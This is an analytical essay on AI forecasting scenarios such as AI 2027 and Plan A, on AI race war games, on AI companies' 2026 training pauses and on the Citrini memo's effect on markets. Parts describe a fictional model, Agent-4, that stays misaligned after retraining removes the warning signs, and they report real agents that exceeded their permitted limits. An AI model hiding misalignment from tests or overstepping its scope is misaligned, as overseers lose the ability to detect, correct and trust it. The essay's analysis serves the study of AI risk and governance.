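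A fair test of the story itself would compare it with trend lines available in April 2025. For revenue, the trend is nearly as accurate as the scenario. OpenAI's run rate was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and some of the survey's participants assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling gives $16.5 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario and an actual figure of about $20 billion. On SWE-bench, the scenario was less accurate than even a forecast of no change. Scores rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, so that forecast would have missed by 2.5 percentage points, while the scenario missed by 10.5.

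These two measures suggest that storytelling added little to the numbers for 2025, but two are too few to be sure, and the same comparison for all 15 would be worth doing. The 2021 story is better evidence for the method. Kokotajlo took his model sizes from existing trends, but he couldn't have used a trend line to predict that companies would make models think for longer before answering, or that chatbots' feelings would become a problem for the companies' public image.

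Sceptics have made predictions about 2027 too. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work (Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries), so Brundage can't win unless AI can do at least one of those. Marcus has committed to a date, but the bet isn't a very good test of *AI 2027*. He might win it during a takeoff, because an AI could automate most AI research while still writing mediocre screenplays.

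Companies' predictions can be harder to grade. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, explains why it probably won't come true, and criticizes Anthropic for not saying what should happen before then. A scenario includes those intermediate steps, so it was possible to tell in February 2026 that progress was behind *AI 2027*'s schedule. A prediction that gave only a final date could not have been checked that early.

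### The scenarios nobody grades

People grade *What 2026 looks like* because it turned out well. Other participants in the 2021 workshop also wrote about the 2020s, but nobody counts their failed predictions. Judging scenarios as a forecasting method only by the ones that attracted attention is survivorship bias.

Luck could easily produce a famous success. Suppose 20 people write scenarios, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking prescient a few years later. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Readers would hear about the successful scenario and might conclude that scenario writing works, or that this writer has a gift for it.

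Bias in which forecasts people remember can hide good ones as well as bad ones. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's 2021 post spent half an hour listing predictions, including that AI models could pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023. Models could do so that year, but few people remember the reader. If a casual list also contained striking successes, well-informed people in 2021 may have been able to foresee more than Kokotajlo's fame suggests.

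*AI 2027* suffers less from this problem because it became famous before anyone could check it. But much of its early credibility came from the 2021 story. Forecasters who get noticed after a great success have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so their next forecast will probably do a little worse. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

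*2025 in AI predictions* is a less selective record that collects many people's claims about the year, including those that failed. One person predicted that an AI would score 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. Another expected a small model that learned continuously and matched GPT-4 within six months, which didn't happen. The list still depends on which claims its compiler came across, and most are single predictions, so it can't show whether writing a whole story improves forecasts.

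A better sample would include every dated AI scenario published in some period, whether or not anyone remembers it. Researchers could start with everything from the 2021 workshop, the earlier scenarios by L Rudolf L and Josh C, the roughly 15 entries to the *AI 2027* contest, and CFG's five futures. CFG never offered its futures as best guesses, so those would need a separate category. Two people who didn't know how events had turned out would extract the claims, which is still possible for 2027 and later but not for 2025. Other people would then grade the claims against both a simple trend line and probability forecasts made on the same day. The contest entries would be especially useful because they were all written at about the same time and most never became famous.

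## What scenarios and role-play show about decisions in AI companies

A scenario whose dates turn out wrong can still help people think through a decision before they have to make it. The biggest decision in *AI 2027* is the Oversight Committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4, and it gives enough detail for readers to work out what each member would have to consider.

### The committee's vote

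The White House sets up the committee because it has grown nervous about both OpenBrain's power and its AI. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back down after employees protest. So the executives responsible for Agent-4 help decide its future, while the safety researchers who want to stop using it can only argue for that.

None of the members know whether Agent-4 is misaligned. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the probes that detect thoughts of deception also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm so far has been false. The safety team's experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that the company's training wouldn't remove misalignment and its tests wouldn't detect it. A reassuring test result is therefore weak evidence that Agent-4 is aligned, but the tests' weakness doesn't show that it is misaligned.

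| Option | If Agent-4 is misaligned | If Agent-4 is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using it, with extra safety training and monitoring | Humans may lose control of AI | OpenBrain continues at almost full speed |
| Stop using it and go back to Agent-3 | Humans gain time to find the problem but may lose the lead to China | OpenBrain gives up its lead for nothing |
| Stop, and hold China back by an attack or a last-minute treaty | Humans gain more time but risk a war or failed talks | The same risks, for nothing |

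Suppose a member thinks that losing control of AI would be 20 times as bad as losing the lead, and that stopping would certainly lose the lead. She should vote to stop if she thinks continuing has more than a 5% chance of ending in loss of control. A colleague who thinks loss of control would be only twice as bad should vote to stop only if he thinks the chance is above 50%. They can agree about the evidence and still vote differently, so more tests on Agent-4 might not resolve their disagreement.

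The two-month lead is also an unreliable guide to how long DeepCent would need to catch up. DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, so it might need about four months if OpenBrain stood still. In the slowdown ending it draws level by December, roughly two months after the vote, because OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a more transparent but weaker model. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-4 could make research 70 times as fast, while its replacement barely reaches 20 times.

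The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, proposes the option in the first row. In the race ending, OpenBrain adjusts its written rules for the model and retrains it a little. The warning signs go away, but the model is still misaligned. A real board could guard against this by agreeing beforehand on what evidence, besides the warning signs going away, would show that a fix had worked.

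How much a company loses by stopping depends partly on decisions that other people have already made. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. White House staff had drawn up this plan before the crisis. A committee member who knew about it would have had less reason to fear a slowdown, and without the plan, voting to slow down might have looked reckless.

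### What the authors learned from the endings

The team couldn't write a believable ending with a long slowdown, which affects how one should read the good ending, where the slowdown is short. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the good ending, and Lifland agreed. He said all the authors would at least accept that the people in it couldn't be very confident of success. They had only a few extra months, the race was still on and takeoff was still uncomfortably fast. China's AIs are misaligned even in this ending.

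The vote to slow down improves humanity's odds but doesn't make it safe. If that is right, the committee meets too late, and the more useful decisions come before a rival is two months behind. This conclusion is about the scenario's model of the world, but it would have been hard to reach from a list of principles, because "slow down if the AI looks dangerous" sounds sufficient until someone has to decide how long to slow down.

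Kokotajlo gave another example in *forecasts vs. fiction*, from an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. In it, one company starts an intelligence explosion and the others are a couple of months behind. He realised that the trailing companies would suddenly have an interest in raising the alarm about safety and calling for regulation. Their warnings might be correct, but a government that knew of this motive would want to check them.

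### Role-play with governments, companies and AIs

In a tabletop exercise, someone with a plan can't make everyone cooperate with it, because other people make the other side's decisions. The AI Futures Project's game begins just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. China has stolen the coder's weights and is running its own copy. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists.

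Most games end with superintelligence, according to the AI Futures Project, but the route varies. Sometimes governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI may follow human intentions or be misaligned. There are always cyberattacks, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. The team gives these frequencies only loosely, and the starting point it chose already includes a theft and a close race. The results are better evidence of how people might react to that situation than of how likely it is to arise.

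The surprise Kokotajlo remembers best is the AI-built lie detector, which led to a coup in one game but also changed the treaty talks. Advisers on both sides had been asking how they could know that the other side would comply. Each country could now use the machine to ask the other's entire leadership every day whether, to the best of their knowledge, any of their people were breaking the treaty. Anyone who cheated would have to do so without the chain of command noticing.

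Before the game, nobody on the team had been thinking about an AI-designed device for verifying a treaty. The game doesn't show that such a device is possible, and both governments would have to trust it, which would be hard if the AI that designed it might be misaligned. But the game did raise a specific question for anyone who says that a treaty is impossible because nobody could verify it: would that still be true with tools that AI might invent during takeoff?

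### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

A similar game, Intelligence Rising, has a longer published record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

The standard version has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. On each turn a team chooses only two policy actions, which can be almost anything, so it has to leave some problems alone. It also divides its research effort among projects on a chart of possible AI technologies. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and they can keep moves secret. For instance, Microsoft's team might sign a treaty promising to pause advanced research until the safety work is finished, then continue in secret. The facilitator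 then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget, influence, military strength and hacking ability.

Near the end of the game, teams try to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often succeed on the last turn. The facilitator rolls dice for each team's system to see whether it is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. If each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system, 64% with two and 51% with three. The facilitator typically has to roll even when no team has broken an agreement to go slowly.

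Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted their observations into twelve groups of recurring patterns. Some of these come partly from the way the game works.

| Pattern | What tends to happen | What in the design encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Governments and companies steal research | Teams can act in secret and have hacking ability to spend |
| Late interest in safety | Companies stress safety to governments but leave the work until the end | Safety projects compete with other research for the same resources |
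| Attacks by the runner-up | A team about to lose tries to sabotage the leader | Each team has its own conditions for winning |
| Slow governments | Officials react to the last problem while companies create the next | The designers made companies run ahead unless governments act early |
| National blocs | Players for China and a Chinese company plan their turns at one table | Very little: the facilitator introduces them as separate teams |

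The national blocs are more informative than the slow governments, because nobody told the players to form them. The designers made governments fall behind by default, so their slowness mainly confirms that players often fail to overcome that handicap. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. That goes too far, because the designers set out to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and their game can show how a race might go wrong but can't independently confirm that there will be one.

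In these games, disruptions to the chip supply slow AI down without stopping it. Players sometimes take strong action on safety early and then turn to other goals, which suggests that a government's first AI law may not predict how much attention it gives to safety later. Agreements rushed through in the last few minutes often break down into cyberattacks or war. The best endings usually depend on players recognizing the problem early, building trust over years, and agreeing to treaties with strict verification.

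All of this rests on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the study with a colleague. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Each facilitator listed lessons separately, and the colleague then led a session in which they grouped the lists. But they had been sharing their observations for years, so they didn't reach their agreement independently. They had also become much more worried that a race could lead to war, which might have changed how they judged doubtful moves in later games.

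The players weren't chief executives. Four of the games were for AI companies, while others were for students, think tanks, insurers and people on training courses. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to. Their expertise makes the moves more realistic, but an expert playing a chief executive has no shareholders, no staff who might resign and no fortune at stake, so she can give up a lead without real consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Players may do worse as the head of a secretive company, a role they see less of than the presidency.

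For these reasons, the number of games that end in war isn't an estimate of the chance of war. The games are better evidence that a particular move is available. If even one player thinks of the lie detector, for example, a treaty plan should consider it.

### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario scrutiny means testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each actor would behave that way. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists six weaknesses that the exercise can reveal.

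| Weakness | Example of a proposal | What the writer has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights, or appeals to values nobody opposes | Develop AGI democratically and multinationally | Who would do what? |
| Bad analogies | Retrain workers, as after earlier automation | What if AI can do the new jobs too? |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | What would the US do with a year's lead? |
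| Optimistic assumptions | Sign an international safety agreement | Why wouldn't the signatories look for ways out? |
| Inconsistencies | Pause AI under a verified treaty | Do the tools for verifying it exist yet? |
| Missing what's important | Make developers liable for harm | How does that help a company choosing between a suspect AI and a lost lead? |

The liability example shows both the strength and the limits of testing a policy against a scenario. In October 2027 of *AI 2027*, the threat of a lawsuit would probably change few votes on the committee. But someone who is mainly worried about criminals misusing AI could write a different story, in which courts still function afterwards and liability makes companies more careful. The team accepts this, and also that a modest policy needn't solve everything. It suggests imagining a scenario in which the modest policy matters, then asking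 how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the main story to reach it.

To catch optimistic assumptions, the team asks whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a treaty holds even though one country could profit by breaking it, the writer has to explain why that country doesn't.

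A reader of the post objected that this test fails with leaders who act out of ego or on a whim, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. An insult on television might change American AI policy without changing the country's incentives. The team had partly allowed for this in a footnote, where they accept that actors can be ignorant or fail to coordinate but ask the writer to make the reason explicit. That rule is sensible for a story with one irrational decision, but it helps less if leaders are often unpredictable, because a plan then has to work despite many different mistakes and the writer can depict only a few.

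The team acknowledges four drawbacks. Readers may get stuck on specifics, since they can't tell from a story which details are firm or which ones matter, and it is hard to write gracefully into a story that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". A busy official can take in a list of principles faster than a story. Writers can also become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The team thinks the biggest drawback may be anchoring, or planning too much around one scenario that may not be very likely. It mentions the simulation heuristic here, and recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

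The team also argues that scenario scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. That is plausible, but the team offers no test of it. Describing her plan succeeding may make a writer surer that it will work, just as Hirt and Markman's baseball fans became surer that a team would win after explaining its victory. Writing a second story in which the plan fails would be an easy precaution.

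Passing the test isn't enough to justify a policy. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client shouldn't hire a firm just because it has a blueprint, but would be right to worry about one that couldn't produce any. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can calculate whether a building will stand up, while a scenario's author decides what every character does. An inventive writer may make a bad policy work on paper, and a writer who knows little about diplomacy may fail to make a good one work. The test would be harder to pass by invention alone if an opponent of the policy wrote the other side's moves.

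### *AI 2040: Plan A*

AI Futures Project tested its own proposal in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all advance slowly together. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

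The authors changed their plan while drafting the story. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So they went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. They say this also changed which policies they consider urgent now. It's probably the best example of what scenario scrutiny can do, because a list of recommendations can include both a treaty and its verification without anyone noticing that work on verification has to start years before the treaty.

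Verification technology is important because a level of cheating that hardly matters in a short pause could decide the outcome of a long one. When they wrote *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered three ways to verify a deal. Spies could look for secret training runs, but the other side might hide them. Inspectors could check that chips were switched off, which is simple but extremely expensive. Or devices built into the chips could report what the chips were doing, if engineers could prevent tampering. The team assumed that each side would suspect the other of hiding some chips, and that 5% of a country's former compute would allow research at roughly 5% of the former speed. At that rate, a country would make less than three weeks' worth of progress in one year but six months' worth in ten, and the whole takeoff in *AI 2027* takes only nine months.

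Plan A mixes recommendation and prediction, and the difference is easy to lose in a story that runs for more than a decade. It recommends that governments adopt the plan, but does not present this as a best guess at what they will do. It then predicts what would happen if they did. If the story shows companies catching up after research becomes public, for example, that is a prediction about a world that has adopted the plan. In the post announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the governments' intervention. That date makes the story concrete, but elsewhere they give a much wider range, saying that smarter-than-human AI will probably arrive within one to ten years.

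This makes Plan A harder to grade than *AI 2027*. If nobody adopts the plan, its predictions about the consequences can't be tested. If governments adopt half of it and things go badly, the authors can reasonably blame the missing half, and critics can reasonably reply that nobody could have expected governments to adopt more. Only narrower predictions can be checked soon, such as how fast verification technology develops when someone funds it.

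The most substantive criticism in the comments on the launch post concerns politics. A reader named Tóth Csaba praised the detail but thought the plan rests on an unstated assumption that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China. He wrote that most politicians see these as two unrelated subjects. He also wanted the plan to consider the possibility that the government simply takes over the AI companies. In Plan A, presidential candidates try out ever more dramatic ideas about AI, and a government takeover would be a simple one that voters who dislike the companies might welcome. He doubted that a deal with China and private ownership of superintelligence could coexist.

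His point about a government takeover has some support in the team's earlier work, since the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a form of soft nationalisation. A government that controlled the companies could make them stop more easily, but it might be less willing to publish their research, and Plan A depends on that research being published. A scenario branch in which the government takes control would be worth writing.

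Axios named more immediate obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only recently come round to AI safety. Kokotajlo answered that a good plan is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it. Plan A also asks critics to compare it with other existing plans for superintelligence rather than with a pleasant future in which nobody has to make hard choices. That is a fair way to choose between plans, but it doesn't make Plan A any more likely to work, and a government might prefer a less ambitious plan that does some good even if China refuses to sign.

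### Does the form hide human choice?

Some critics also argue that a story that puts dates on AI developments may lead readers to stop thinking of the future as something they can change. Saffron Huang, in a response to *AI 2027* quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, called trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the very specific narrative and the emphasis on the authors' credentials together created an illusion for readers who hadn't thought much about AI. According to *forecasts vs. fiction*, she and another critic object that the scenario obscures human leverage and makes doom seem inevitable.

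Kokotajlo replies that the future is a branching tree and that *AI 2027* shows one path through it. He compares humanity to passengers on a bus heading for a cliff, who would be silly to keep quiet for fear that a warning would make the driver accelerate. He hopes more people will see the danger and steer away from it. He also wants optimists, especially those inside AI companies, to write equally concrete accounts of how they would make AI safe and who would control it.

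The vote supports his view, because two people changing their minds saves humanity. But both sit on a committee of ten, and people outside it have much less to do in the scenario. Before the vote in both endings, the public turns against AI, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. Kokotajlo and colleagues give "immense public pressure" as one of the reasons for the committee's decision in the slowdown ending, but the same pressure achieves nothing in the race ending. Because the scenario varies the vote but holds the pressure constant, it doesn't show whether protest, law or diplomacy could change the outcome.

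Huang's criticism is therefore stronger against the choice of branch point than against forecasting in general. A forecast that bad policy will lead to disaster can be a reason to change the policy. But putting the only fork in October 2027, inside one company, makes earlier choices look inevitable. Readers could equally ask what would have happened if OpenBrain's staff had refused to hand research over to Agent-2, or if Congress had required outside tests in 2026.

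AI Futures Project has also tried other forks. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind going into 2027, so a decision by OpenBrain alone to stop no longer means that America has stopped. Plan A moves the main choice to 2029 and gives it to governments. Each new branch addresses part of Huang's complaint, although few readers of the original will read them all.

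### Real decisions in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI companies had begun to make some of these choices. OpenAI and Anthropic had both found that AI agents had exceeded their permitted limits. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks, and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

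OpenAI went further in September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models...* (2026), reported that the company had paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. Soon afterwards Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped a model planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope it was given.

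Like the committee, the companies had worrying evidence about their own models and competitors close behind them. But managers made these decisions without a joint committee with the government, and they had more options than the vote offers. They could pause one kind of training and continue another, or delay a release while still using the model internally. *AI 2027* concentrates on internal use because that is where AI speeds up AI research. Shelving a release does not by itself reduce that danger. OpenAI's September pause comes closer to the choice in the story because it also covered some use of the company's most capable models with tools.

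These pauses count somewhat against the pessimism of *AI 2040*, which in July did not expect the winner of the race to slow down unilaterally to reduce existential risk. Within weeks, two leading companies had stopped some of their most important work without waiting for a treaty. However, a company does not give up its lead by stopping for a few weeks to repair its safeguards, and customers, regulators and its own security staff all give it ordinary reasons to stop. A harder test would be whether it would pause for many months while a competitor overtook it.

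Company leaders seemed to doubt they could pass that test alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seems absurd to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate their pace and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take without anyone else.

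Kokotajlo's unpublished scenario suggested that the companies falling behind would be the ones to call for rules, but in September 2026 two of the leading companies did so. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models. A company trying to catch up may object to a slowdown because it would preserve its rivals' lead. The scenario's reasoning about incentives was believable, but so is the opposite reasoning, and a writer working alone could easily have considered only the first.

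## What published scenarios did to readers, markets and policy

People who write or play through a scenario choose to spend hours on it. A published scenario also reaches people who may see only a headline, and some of them control large sums of money or government policy. The best-documented reaction to a published AI scenario was in financial markets, because share prices reflect investors' trades within minutes, although they don't show the reasons for those trades.

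### The Citrini memo

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah, on Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. It describes a scenario in which optimists are right about AI and the result is bad for the economy. After a short preface, it is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, by which time unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

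In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. One company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million, which is why weak demand doesn't slow the AI industry down. The laid-off workers had been well paid, so consumer spending falls sharply and other companies cut staff to protect their profits.

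AI shopping agents do further damage by comparing every delivery app instead of opening DoorDash out of habit, and by paying in digital currencies to avoid card fees of 2–3%. The software company Zendesk then defaults on a $5 billion loan, the losses reach life insurers, and by mid-2028 investors doubt whether borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages.

The memo's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". That makes it closer to scenario planning than to *AI 2027*, although it describes only one future. Many readers ignored the label. Fortune (2026) called the scenario "scarily plausible", and Arender (2026), in *Bearish blog post batters the market*, said the memo predicted economic pain.

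### What fell on Monday, and why

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% (822 points). The company figures below come from *Stock Market Update* (2026), except those for Visa and Mastercard, which are from Arender, and for DoorDash, which are from SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Company | Fall | Its part in the memo | Other news |
|---|---:|---|---|
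| IBM | 13.1% | None | Anthropic said Claude could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Software companies in general suffer | Anthropic had a new tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Its insurance business holds bad loans | Blue Owl, another private lender, had restricted withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Loses card fees | Nothing specific |
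| American Express | 7.2% | Loses card fees and well-paid customers | Nothing specific |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Main example of a doomed middleman | Nothing specific |
| Mastercard | 5.7% | Loses card fees | Nothing specific |
| Visa | 4.6% | Loses card fees | Nothing specific |

TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* named the memo as the main reason for the selling, and Arender quoted a former Morgan Stanley analyst who said that "every stock that got mentioned got mauled". But Arender's list of stocks that fell includes IBM, which the memo didn't mention, as heise online's *Nervous stock markets* points out.

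The most quoted figure is the Dow's fall of 822 points, and IBM alone accounts for roughly 200 of them. The Dow adds up the share prices of 30 companies, and a one-dollar change in any of them moves the index by about six points. IBM's shares fell by $33.78. American Express, which the memo did name, accounts for about 150 points.

Investors also had tariffs to consider. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's import taxes. He announced a new 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. The Associated Press report on Monday's trading, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), attributed the fall to tariffs and worries about AI, and did not mention Citrini. A snowstorm also hurt airline shares, and Novo Nordisk's shares fell 16.4% after a disappointing drug trial.

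The timing of the fall does little to show what caused it. According to Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before AI fears took hold. Both the memo and the 15% tariff were already public by then, so if either caused the fall, investors took a while to act on it. The memo may have taken that long to reach enough of them.

Investors had also been selling on similar fears for weeks. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 fell by a larger amount, 1.6%, on 12 February, ten days before the memo came out. Software and services shares were already more than 30% below their October peak, according to London South East. The BIS (2026), a bank owned by the world's central banks, also describes investors turning away from large American growth companies in late 2025. Given this selling, the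 market might well have had another bad day without Citrini's memo. The S&P 500 recovered most of the loss on Tuesday, rising 0.8%.

The best evidence that the memo had some effect comes from payments and delivery stocks. Worries that AI would take work from software companies were common before February, but the idea that AI would hurt card companies by making their best customers poorer was much less familiar. *Stock Market Update*, which doesn't mention the memo, attributed the falls in American Express and Capital One to fears that AI could slow spending by people on high incomes. That is Citrini's argument, and there was no other obvious explanation for why so many investors thought of it that day. So the memo probably moved the share prices of some companies it named, but it could have caused anywhere from a small to a substantial part of the fall in the whole market.

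Oninvest quotes Van Geelen, the firm's founder, making the fairly modest claim that the essay was a starting point for investors who were already worried. It also reports that Citrini hadn't bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, so the firm didn't stand to gain from their falls.

### An event study of the same days

Economists use event studies to try to separate the effect of news from ordinary market movements. They first estimate how a share usually moves with a benchmark, then measure how far it departs from that pattern around the event. Suppose a share usually falls 1.2% when the benchmark falls 1%. If the benchmark falls 3% and the share falls 9%, the usual pattern accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the fall, and the remaining 5.4 are the "abnormal" return.

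*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to the same week, but to test the effect of Anthropic's announcements about modernising old code. Its sample has eight companies, including IBM, that sell services for old computer systems, and sixteen financial companies that depend on such systems. Seven software and infrastructure companies are the benchmark.

| Group | Abnormal return, 23–25 February | Abnormal return, 24–25 February |
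|---|---:|---:|
| Service companies | −6.39% | −0.92% |
| Financial companies | −2.61% | +0.26% |

The study centres on 24 February, but subtracting the second column from the first shows that nearly all of the losses came the day before. On 23 February, the service companies lost about 5.5% relative to the benchmark and the financial companies about 2.9%. Investors were reading both the COBOL news and the memo that day. The financial group includes American Express and Capital One, so an effect of Citrini's memo could easily be mistaken for an effect of Anthropic's announcement.

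The study could also understate the damage from AI fears, because those fears may have pulled its benchmark down too. The benchmark includes Microsoft, which fell 3.2% on the Monday, and ServiceNow, whose troubles take up several paragraphs of the memo. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that event studies give biased answers when the model of normal returns is wrong, which it almost always is. They also show that the bias is worst in volatile periods, and February 2026 was volatile.

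A better test would pair each company in the memo with a similar one that Citrini left out, such as another card lender with equally rich customers, and compare their share prices minute by minute. If the named companies' shares fell further as the memo spread, being named probably mattered. Without that comparison, their fall is hard to interpret, because Citrini chose companies that looked vulnerable.

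### Citadel Securities, Krugman and the Martians

Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities published *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply by its strategist Frank Flight. It opens by remarking that economists struggle to forecast payrolls two months ahead, yet people were inferring the future of work from a hypothetical story on Substack. It notes that unemployment was 4.28%, job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and daily use of AI at work was stable.

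Flight mainly argues that AI can improve itself quickly without companies adopting it quickly. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the easy uses run out. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini describes would also need far more computing power, which would drive up its price. Companies would keep people for any task where the computing cost more than they do.

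He also argues that the story breaks the rules of national accounting. Everything an economy produces counts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so output can't boom while total demand collapses. This is a good objection to the memo's "Ghost GDP", output that supposedly appears in the statistics without circulating, but it doesn't apply to the later chapters, because by the middle of 2027 output in the story is falling too.

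The economist Paul Krugman also rejected the economics of Citrini's scenario. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he argued that cheaper goods would leave other people with more to spend, which would offset the losers' cutbacks unless the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by much more than the winners raised theirs. He saw no evidence of that. Citrini tries to show how it could happen in its chapters on software loans and mortgages, so the disagreement is about how much debt depends on office workers' salaries.

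A milder version of the story, in which AI leads to something like the "Engels' pause" without a crash, is easier to defend. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a discussion of this pause, a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated. *A New Kind of AI Worry* (Kent Clark Center, 2026) describes the center's survey of finance experts, in which 61% were uncertain whether an AI productivity boom would substantially lower the share prices of companies with many office workers, and 29% disagreed that it would. The economist Anil Kashyap objected that large organisations in the memo change course far too quickly.

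Krugman was more cautious about the memo's effect on the market, saying that it "may have played a role". He compared it with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. In his account, thousands of Americans panicked because they were already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war, much as investors in 2026 were already anxious about tariffs and the risk of war with Iran.

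The comparison may be better than he intended, because in both cases journalists had an appealing story about fiction causing chaos and little way to measure how much it had caused. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938, since few people were listening to Welles and most of those knew that it was a play.

Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, a response to the memo, describes a prediction market in which the scenario counts as having happened if three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. This response was more useful than most of the argument about the memo because it lets people who disagree about the story bet on the same conditions.

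### Who read *AI 2027*, and what they made of it

*AI 2027* had no visible effect on share prices. Most of the evidence for its reach comes from important people who said they had read it, above all Vice President JD Vance, whom Kokotajlo and his colleagues had written in as the winner of the 2028 election. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

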